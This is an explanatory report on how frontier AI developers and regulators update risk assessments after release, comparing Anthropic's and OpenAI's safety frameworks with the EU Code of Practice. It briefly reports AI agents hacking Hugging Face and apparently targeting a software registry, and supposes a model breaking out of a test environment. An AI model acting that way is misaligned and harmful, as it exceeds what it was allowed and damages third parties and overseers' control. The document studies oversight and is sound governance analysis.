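# Updating AI risk assessments between model releases

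## What is an AI risk assessment, and when is one made?

An AI risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely harm from an AI system is and how severe it would be, given the system's abilities and the safeguards around it. Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, make these assessments, as do government institutes, nonprofit evaluators and panels of scientists. Most assessments focus on very large harms, such as help with making a biological weapon, or sabotage by an AI system that its developer relies on.

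Developers do much of this work shortly before they release a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a panel of experts, major developers assess new models before deployment to determine whether the models need additional safeguards. But a model's risk can change after release. The developer may train it further, connect it to new tools or let it compute for longer on each question, and outsiders may discover abilities that nobody had found before release. How closely assessments follow these changes depends partly on the type of document, and several types have similar names.

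### The documents

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find an exploitable flaw in software. Developers, government institutes and specialist firms all run these tests. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes them from safety evaluations, which measure how readily a model causes or contributes to harm in response to a given request. Anthropic uses the safety results to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to include and what safety research to do next. Neither kind of test amounts to a risk assessment. A model with expert knowledge of virology, for example, may pose little risk with good filters but a great deal without them.

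*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Test scores alone don't supply that argument. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long written safety cases, starting from the presumption that a system is unsafe until shown otherwise. The developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for flaws in it, and a board or regulator reads it before deciding whether to go ahead. In the paper's sample, the developer must show that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths, which no developer can yet do. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, says that full and correct safety cases are not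 yet possible, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the approaches as nascent. A safety case covers one system and sits under the developer's safety framework, the company-wide policy on which risks to test for, when to test, and what to do about the results.

The system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a particular model. Customers, researchers and journalists read it, mostly to learn the reasons for a decision the company has already made. Developers rarely revise it after publication, and the changes listed for two of Anthropic's system cards did not alter any judgement about risk. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company corrected one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%, added links and tidied some wording. The only entry in the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 corrects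 a phrase about a token limit.

A risk report covers all of a developer's models together, whether or not one of them is about to come out. The first that Anthropic issued under its current policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, takes in models that the company runs only internally and weighs the safeguards as well as the abilities. It contains four ratings:

| Risk | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
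|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a risk report states whether the company believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. The public version is redacted, and outside reviewers may see more.

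Every risk report describes the situation on a particular day, called its coverage date. Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covered the period to 15 July (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, so its independent opinion was about models as they had stood 113 days earlier.

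Governments and expert panels also publish risk estimates for the whole field. Ministers and legislators use documents such as the *International AI Safety Report*, on which no launch depends, when they decide what to regulate or fund. Some outside bodies have begun to do comparable work with access to confidential company information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All of this work is difficult because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra points to this problem and considers it hard to put a confident bound on the risk even for a period of months.

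### Release as the checkpoint

Evaluators need a fixed version of a model to test. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, change continually during training, and the products around it change after release. Evaluators have a short period between training and release when they can examine one version with one set of safeguards. Under a company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), staff therefore repeat their evaluations as a model nears or completes training.

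At that point, the developer can also still delay the release, add filters, restrict access or keep the model in-house, and no customer has yet built a business on it. The *International AI Safety Report* gives an example from 2025. Tests of Claude Opus 4 did not show definitively that the model had reached Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections, but the company could not rule out that further testing would show this, so it released the model with those protections in place. If the same doubt had arisen six months later, acting on it would have meant changing a service already in use.

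Public attention is another reason to assess a model at release. Journalists read the system card in the week it appears, and outside testers organise their work around launches. For example, the security firm Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on each new release for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which held 78 model reports in November 2026. A developer that skipped its assessment at release would face questions at once, and would attract much more notice than if it skipped one in the fifth month after release.

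The case for release as the main checkpoint is even stronger for models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of published weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) start from this difference in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot see who uses them or force anyone to install a correction, and a skilled user can train the safeguards away. They therefore want developers to attack their own model before release, including by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples) for malicious purposes, to find the worst that a well-equipped outsider could make it do. They cite the staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners evaluated the model first, broader access followed, and the weights came last. If a developer concludes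 only after publishing the weights that the risk was unacceptable, all it can do is help everyone else prepare.

None of this shows that one check is enough. Tse and colleagues themselves ask developers to re-test the affected parts whenever training methods, tools or the way a model is released change materially, and they warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases that each look acceptable. A second objection, made in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, is that pre-deployment testing cannot catch a system that misbehaves during training or while the company uses it internally. Internal use is routine. For example, Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.6, like its other frontier models, inside the company first. In August it also disclosed a model, known only as Model 2, that it has no plans to release, so a rule that ties assessments to releases would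 not cover it.

Assessing risk only at release is easier to defend now that releases are frequent, because the next assessment is never far away. Anthropic issued system cards on 28 May, 30 June and 24 July 2026. But each card concerns the new model, while people go on using the old ones. A new assessment may also rely on an old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its judgement partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. If that earlier assessment is out of date, the error carries over into the later one.

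Opinion has been moving towards more frequent checks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models before deployment. It recommends continuous assessment inside the companies, with detailed reports at least quarterly. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's.

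### One model over eight months

The table uses an imaginary model, Heron, to show what a developer would miss by updating its risk assessments only at releases. The developer finishes training Heron on 1 February and replaces it on 1 October. The last column lists the documents that would change under this release-only rule.

| Date | Event | Bearing on the risk | Documents that change |
|---|---|---|---|
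| 1 February | Training ends and staff begin to use Heron | Internal risks begin | Evaluation results and a draft safety case, all internal |
| 1 March | Public release | Millions of people gain access | System card published, safety case approved |
| 10 April | A fine-tuning update improves Heron's programming | Greater ability, and perhaps weaker refusals | None |
| 20 May | A new agent product gives Heron a browser, a memory and repeated attempts | Heron can carry out tasks that it could previously only describe | None |
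| 1 July | The developer allows ten times as much computing per answer | Heron solves problems that it failed in February | None |
| 5 August | A rival's model, trained in a similar way, breaks out of a test environment | Heron is unchanged, but similar behaviour from it now looks more likely | None |
| 10 September | An outside laboratory publishes a harder test, on which Heron does well | Heron is unchanged, but the February tests now look too easy | None at the developer |
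| 1 October | Heron 2 replaces it | The assessment starts afresh | System card and safety case for Heron 2 |

The update, the agent product and the larger computing budget are post-training enhancements, which are changes that make an already trained model more capable. The rival's incident and the outside test change only what a well-informed person should believe about Heron. A developer that watches its own product closely might notice the enhancements but ignore the August and September news, because that news involved no change to its own systems.

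Much also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, gives a separate set of safety results for an update to two existing models, with sections on jailbreaks, health and alignment. That practice would alter the April row, but probably not the May and July rows, because the weights did not change in those cases.

The safety case could have allowed for some of this in advance. The sample case by Buhl, Sett and colleagues includes a margin for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolds (the software that turns a model into an agent), and for further training that uses roughly a tenth of the original computing. Once the system has used up the margin, the developer must write a new case. Heron's April update might fit within the margin. The agent product would then use some of what was left, and by July somebody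 would have to measure how much remained. Under a release-only rule, nobody has that job. The August incident concerns the model's inclinations, so it falls outside the margin, which covers only capabilities.

A periodic risk report would cover part of the rest. If it covered information up to 15 July and was published in mid-August, it could include the update, the agent product and the computing budget. It would miss the incident and the outside test, and readers would still be relying on a description from July on the day Heron was retired.

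### Three different failures

Suppose that by October the published assessment of Heron is too favourable. One possibility is that nobody looked again, because no rule or habit led anyone to collect the evidence that existed. The same sort of thing can happen with safeguards as well as abilities. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons were off for contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. During that time, in its February Risk Report, Anthropic listed such filters among the protections behind a rating of "very low but not negligible". The remedy for this failure is a trigger, a condition set in advance that requires someone to reassess.

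Assessors can also review new evidence and change their estimate too little, for example by raising a probability from 1% to 1.5% when the evidence warrants 4%. Reassessing more often may not fix this. Outsiders will find it hard to detect, because an unchanged "very low" could mean that nobody looked, that a real increase was too small to change the wording, or that a careful reassessment found nothing new. Even when two parties study the same models, a disagreement does not show which of them has misjudged the evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

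The last possibility is that the developer correctly raised its risk estimate but didn't change its safeguards, access or training plans. That is not a failure if the benefits still outweigh the higher risk, so the useful test is whether the developer would have released the model in the same way if it had known in March what it knows now. After incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress sent Anthropic a letter. It noted that OpenAI had quarantined the research model involved in its incident and held back its largest planned training run while it validated its safeguards. The letter asked whether Anthropic would hold comparable training runs or deployments until METR had completed its review.

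## What do companies promise about reassessing between releases?

Anthropic and OpenAI set out in their safety frameworks when they will reassess a model's risk. Early versions of Anthropic's framework used numerical triggers, such as a fourfold increase in the computing power used to build its models, but the company has since dropped them. It now reassesses mainly on a schedule, while OpenAI does so mainly when it judges that something important has changed.

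Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed reassessing models after release in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), before either company's current rules existed. It was one of several minimum safety standards they proposed for frontier AI. The group included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They pointed out that the assessed risk of a model in use may change because of new information or new ways to enhance it. They said developers should repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards if anyone discovered something significant about the model's abilities. They doubted that companies would do enough without government intervention.

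A rule of this kind works only if somebody is looking for new information and recognises it as significant. A schedule avoids this problem because the company runs the tests even when nobody has noticed a change.

### Numerical triggers

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic scheduled evaluations every three months. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements.

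Effective compute measures the resources used to train a model, counting better algorithms as well as more hardware. If a developer trains its new model with three times as much computing, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute rises ninefold. The measure leaves out many changes made to a model after training. For example, connecting a model to a browser adds nothing to the computing used to train it, but may let it do far more. The time limit was meant to catch such changes. For Heron, the imaginary model in the previous section, a six-month limit would have required a new assessment around 1 August, late enough to include the April update, the agent product and the larger computing budget. A three-month limit would have required one around 1 May as well.

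The 2023 policy also called for a safety buffer. Evaluators had to design tests that would give warning while a model still needed about six times its effective compute to reach a dangerous capability. If the next assessment came after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that had passed would still have a 1.5-fold margin (6 ÷ 4). Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that existing techniques could not predict it with confidence. The October 2024 version called for only informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the model's abilities.

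Anthropic also found the three-month schedule hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) reports in its online log of policy changes that one round of evaluations in 2024 finished three days late. The company says the delay let its teams improve their methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and that the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A three-day delay is weak evidence for adding three months, but the company had also found that the shorter interval made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Tests without these techniques can make a model look less capable than it is, and repeating them every three months would not correct this. A longer interval, however, gives the model more time to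 change before anyone tests it again.

Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The rewrite also changed the possible consequences of an assessment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Under that rule, a late evaluation could delay a pause. Anthropic now commits unconditionally only to its own plans and treats its more demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry.

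Anthropic's current policy still uses effective compute, but to define a danger threshold. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research met if, among other conditions, AI progress became twice as fast as the baseline. In the policy's example, the baseline is a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, so doubling the rate would mean two ninefold increases in a year, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

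The same figures show how the compute trigger, which the company dropped, would bring assessments forward automatically when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 / ln *g* years, which is about 7.6 months at ninefold growth and about 3.8 months at 81-fold growth. Under a calendar schedule, assessments come early only if the company chooses to report early, which it can always do.

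### Anthropic's calendar

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It requires a risk report every three to six months, with a coverage date at most 30 days before publication. Each report must cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, the internal models covered must include any that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

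These limits allow a gap of about seven months between an important event and the first risk report that has to mention it. For example, if Anthropic published a report on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, that report wouldn't have to mention an event of 16 July, and the next report wouldn't be due for another six months, in the middle of February. Anthropic may include information from after the coverage date, but does not promise that it will be complete.

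Anthropic added the coverage date in version 3.4 because it wanted risk reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain applicable for several months, which is difficult if staff must add the latest changes at short notice. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a long document, and the downside would be small if important events reliably prompted an update in the meantime.

The policy requires off-cycle updates on the risks of an individual model in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. In the second case, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination,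 regardless of when staff began using the model.

Both conditions require a new model, or a new version that the company treats as one. If Heron's developer followed these rules, it would not have to do an off-cycle analysis for the agent product in May, the larger computing budget in July or the rival's incident in August. The April update is less clear, because the developer might treat the fine-tuned version as a separate model. Even then, it would have to do an analysis only if it also judged that version significantly more capable.

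The rule guards against a series of small improvements across new models, because Anthropic has to compare each one with models whose risks it has already analysed. If it released two slightly better models without analysing them, it could not compare a third only with the second. The rule requires no similar comparison for a single model that gains tools, computing time and better prompts over several months.

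Changes in safeguards are also usually disclosed only in the next report. Anthropic promises either to keep protections as its risk reports describe them or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in later reports. It also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Readers therefore cannot assume that every protection described in the current report is still working. The missing filters on contractors' chats, described in the previous section, show that a gap in protection can last for months.

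Anthropic's next report must, however, discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards and how they affected the overall risk. It must also explain how Anthropic decided to use any new high-risk models internally between reports, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This gives staff a reason to keep good records, since they will have to defend the decisions later. But the review happens after the fact, and it applies more clearly to decisions about models than to a new tool or an outside discovery.

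About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Because the reviewers assess procedure and not substance, they could establish whether a report was late but would not judge whether the company was right to consider a model only slightly more capable than its predecessor. The company can also change the rules. It issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, including one in May that changed the approach to off-cycle updates. It must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences.

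### OpenAI's judgement of what has changed

The older of OpenAI's two frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. No set interval or amount of compute triggers a reassessment, but the framework covers more kinds of change than Anthropic's off-cycle rules. It can cover a new agent, even one that only OpenAI's staff use, if the agent substantially extends what AI systems can do. It can also cover a significant change in how people use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features. In Heron's case, the agent product would probably have required a new assessment, and the larger computing budget might have.

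The framework also covers small updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability. This rule applies only once the company notices the increase, which it may not do without running the tests that the rule would require. A quick automated test on every update would solve much of the problem, and OpenAI does describe automated evaluations suited to frequent releases. But by default, OpenAI requires no extra safety measures for a fine-tuned version of a model below the "High" danger threshold unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. In ambiguous cases, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

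OpenAI treats any single attempt to measure a model's abilities as a lower bound, since people keep finding better scaffolds and ways to use models. It says it watches for such advances and will reassess its evaluations "as needed". It also promises that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. These promises cover changes that a rule requiring assessment only at release would miss, but they have no deadlines, and outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has decided that no reassessment was needed.

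OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. When it published the framework on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, the newer framework comes closest to listing triggers for reassessment. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined, it will complete a new risk assessment and update its report on the model as appropriate. The framework gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's abilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

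OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's rules, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The exception for an upcoming release saves staff from revising a report just before they write another. But customers may keep using the older model, and the new model's report will not necessarily revisit the old one's risks. The exception for unchanged abilities is broad, because a model's risk can also rise when its safeguards weaken or when people learn that it behaves worse than they had thought. In those cases, OpenAI would have to rely on its general commitment to act when the basis for accepting the risk is undermined.

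OpenAI says it "may" run lighter tests at other times, such as when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed. These tests could give the early warning that a full assessment is too slow to provide, but OpenAI does not commit to running them. It does commit to recording, for each model, the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. If it published those conditions, outsiders could check whether any had occurred.

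These rules are unclear about incidents at other companies. OpenAI lists evidence from other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments, but does not say whether a serious incident at another company would lead to an updated report. It explicitly mentions incidents elsewhere in the industry as a reason to revisit its framework, which it does at least once a year. Such a review could change the company's procedures without changing its risk estimate for any particular model.

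The table compares the three current documents.

| Framework | Calendar | Compute | New model | Enhancement | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Risk report every 3–6 months | None | Off-cycle analysis if significantly more capable, or significantly riskier in internal use | Next risk report | Next risk report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | None | None | Evaluation before deployment | Covered if it significantly changes abilities or conditions of use | Review if there is evidence that safeguards are failing |
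| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Decision every 6 months on whether to update | None | Evaluation before deployment | Update as appropriate if it materially undermines the case for accepting the risk (EU) | Same rule for a serious incident (EU) |

Anthropic's promise to report on a fixed schedule is the easiest of these promises to check, since anyone can see whether a report has appeared. OpenAI's rules cover more of the ways risk can change, but nearly all of them depend on the company deciding that a change is material or significant. A company could combine the two approaches by reporting on a fixed schedule and naming events, such as the launch of a new agent product, that always require a quick test.

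### How outsiders grade the promises

Many other developers have published frameworks, and their promises tend to be vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

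Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. The median score for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring as well as safeguards, was 21%.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, one of the lowest sets of results. Their frameworks focus on familiar categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and do not describe a process for detecting new threats. A company without such a process might retest its model on schedule after release and still miss a danger that none of its tests covers.

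The SaferAI researchers want companies to keep checking that safeguards work, because better scaffolds and new attacks can make existing protections inadequate even if the model doesn't change. They would also prefer explicit rules that commit a company in advance to a measurable level of protection once a risk indicator reaches a set level. Most frameworks instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. OpenAI's 2026 rules on updating its reports use similar wording.

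The scores reflect whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and grading involved subjective judgement. The standard was nuclear power and aviation, which is a high bar for a young field, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The grades are also out of date for the companies discussed here. Anthropic earned its 34% before the 2026 rewrite introduced regular risk reports and removed the compute trigger, and OpenAI was graded before it published its Frontier Governance Framework.

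The researchers also caution that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. Companies can do less than they promise, but they can also do more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and to early signs that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped some research systems from running frontier models with code or internet tools, and paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have critical abilities, and it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the rating after further tests.

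OpenAI tightened its safeguards in response to an incident and partial evidence, without waiting for a launch. It also concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing Preparedness Framework, which it promised to revise. Until a company writes such a response into its rules, outsiders have little reason to expect it again, especially if the next incident attracts less attention.

Both companies have since begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Anthropic already had an embedded METR team. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, lists embedded evaluators and risk assessment requirements as two of his five principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part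 2*. Evaluators inside a company may notice a new agent product or a failed safeguard within days, but their access does not by itself oblige the company to revise its risk assessment.

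## What does the law require between releases?

European Union rules list many reasons for developers to reassess a model after release. California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, require much less. Both states require companies to report certain assessments and incidents, but mostly let them decide when to reassess a model.

### The EU's Code of Practice

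The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, details what developers should do throughout a model's life. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act, but must show in some other way that they meet them. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission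 body that enforces these rules, expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its chapters by another route. Companies that don't sign are not committed to the Code's exact deadlines, though. For serious incidents, the Act requires only that they report "without undue delay".

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, signatories commit to running lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout a model's life. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training compute, a wider group of users, more compute per answer, or a change in the model's affordances, such as tool access. Each company chooses its own triggers, but must justify them in its safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The commitment to test is firmer than in OpenAI's own framework, under which the company "may" run such tests.

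Developers must also monitor their models after release and give independent evaluators free access to them, including a version with the fewest safeguards. This access gives evaluators a chance to find what the developer has missed. The developer cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, it must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, the developer might write that the explanation would no longer hold if Heron could break into a well-defended network without help. If a later test showed that Heron could do this, a condition the developer had listed would be met, giving it a reason to update the report.

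Measure 7.6 lists this as one of five grounds for an update. The table matches them to the events in Heron's history.

| Ground for updating the Model Report | Events in Heron's history |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in advance comes true | Depends on the list |
| The model's abilities, inclinations or affordances change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing per answer | April update, May agent product, July computing budget |
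| People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways | May agent product |
| A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one | August incident at a rival |
| New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, or testing methods improve materially | September test from an outside laboratory |

The list covers every event after Heron's release, including the two that involved no change to Heron. None of the company rules in the previous section clearly covered them all.

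The Code is strictest about changes the developer makes on purpose. If such a change calls for an update, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version. If the agent product materially undermined the original case for Heron, the developer would have had to do this work before launching the product in May. It could reuse any parts of the old assessment that still held, which makes the rule more practical for a company that ships changes every few weeks.

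### What the Code leaves to developers

The duty to update applies when a developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The developer makes this judgement about its own work and may be reluctant to conclude that a product already on sale needs a new assessment. The AI Office could argue afterwards that the grounds existed and the developer should have recognised them, but it would need to know the facts.

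The wording also leaves room for disagreement about incidents. On a strict reading, any near miss with a similar model is a ground for an update. The Code's rule on reviewing a company's whole framework counts only incidents that are likely to indicate unacceptable risk. Measure 7.6 has no such condition, which supports the strict reading. But one near miss could then trigger full assessments at several companies, so developers will probably prefer to ask first whether the incident affects their own case. They also have to decide whether a rival's model is "similar" to theirs, often without knowing much about how the rival trained it.

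Most updates have no fixed deadline. The developer should finish an update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it, and then has five business days after approving it internally to share it with the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, so a thorough update could easily take more than a month. If Heron's developer had started on 5 August, the day of the rival's incident, and taken eight weeks, it would have finished the day before Heron was retired.

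The delay can be longer when one assessment relies on another. A developer can skip some of the work for a model that it considers at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". If the earlier model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped, which is nearly as long as the seven months Heron was on sale.

The reporting requirement has another gap, for models that a company never sells. Signatories promise to assess risks during development too, but they must send the AI Office a Model Report only when they are about to put a model on the market. An internal model like Anthropic's Model 2 might therefore never have one.

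### The dispute over six-monthly reports

A signatory must also give the AI Office an updated Model Report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. OpenAI's six-month rule, described in the previous section, closely follows this one and has much the same exemptions. Heron's update would have been due around 1 September. If its developer had planned to release Heron 2 in mid-September, the exemption for an upcoming release would have let it skip the update.

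*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to the six-monthly reports in an earlier draft of the Code, which would cover whether a company's framework was adequate and whether the company was following it. The paper names no author, but it consistently favours fewer obligations for model developers. It argued that the reports "are not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers into producing redundant documents. It wanted companies to update their frameworks and Model Reports when "major shifts in a model's risk profile" made this necessary.

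This is a fair objection to a rule that makes experts rewrite a report when nothing has happened. Anthropic gave a similar reason for abandoning its three-month testing schedule. The final Code partly meets the objection, because companies review their frameworks every 12 months unless something prompts an earlier review, and the six-month rule for Model Reports has exemptions.

But the paper's alternative has the same weakness as OpenAI's rules. A company can respond to a major shift only if it notices one, whereas a fixed schedule requires it to check regardless. This matters most when changes are small. If Heron became 10% better at some dangerous task every month, no single month's change would look like a major shift, but after six months Heron would be 77% better (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77).

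This reply supports regular testing more than regular reporting. A developer could run a short set of tests every month or two and write a full report only if the results had changed. The Code allows this, since a date can trigger lighter tests. But the exemption for unchanged models weakens the schedule where it would be most useful. If Heron's developer had left the model alone after March, it could have skipped the September report despite the August incident. It would then have had to recognise the incident's importance without a schedule to prompt it.

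### Deadlines for incidents

The Code is much more precise about how soon developers must report serious incidents. Under Measure 9.3, the time limit starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and depends on the harm:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
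| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the developer is doing about it. The analysis of causes can come later. The developer sends further reports at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it.

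The developer must investigate the causes of an incident to inform its risk assessment, but filing these reports does not in itself oblige it to redo that assessment. A serious incident is one of the grounds for updating the Model Report, and the developer must carry out a new assessment if the incident has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. A near miss can also make a new assessment necessary, even though the Code does not require a separate incident report for it. The AI Office may therefore learn of a breach within five days but wait months to learn whether the developer still considers the model safe enough.

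It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had notified the AI Office when its agents hacked Hugging Face, but had filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim they had tried to exploit security flaws. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but warn that future incidents may not be. If a company reads the reporting duty narrowly, the AI Office may never learn of smaller incidents that should have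 prompted a new assessment.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For models that were already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025, enforcement starts only in 2027 (SCL, 2025, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*), so the AI Office cannot yet enforce the rules on some of the oldest risk assessments.

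The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the highest-risk models, according to Mätzler. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that more than 30 companies received requests. The topics included cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, which could help it learn of problems that a developer has missed or not disclosed.

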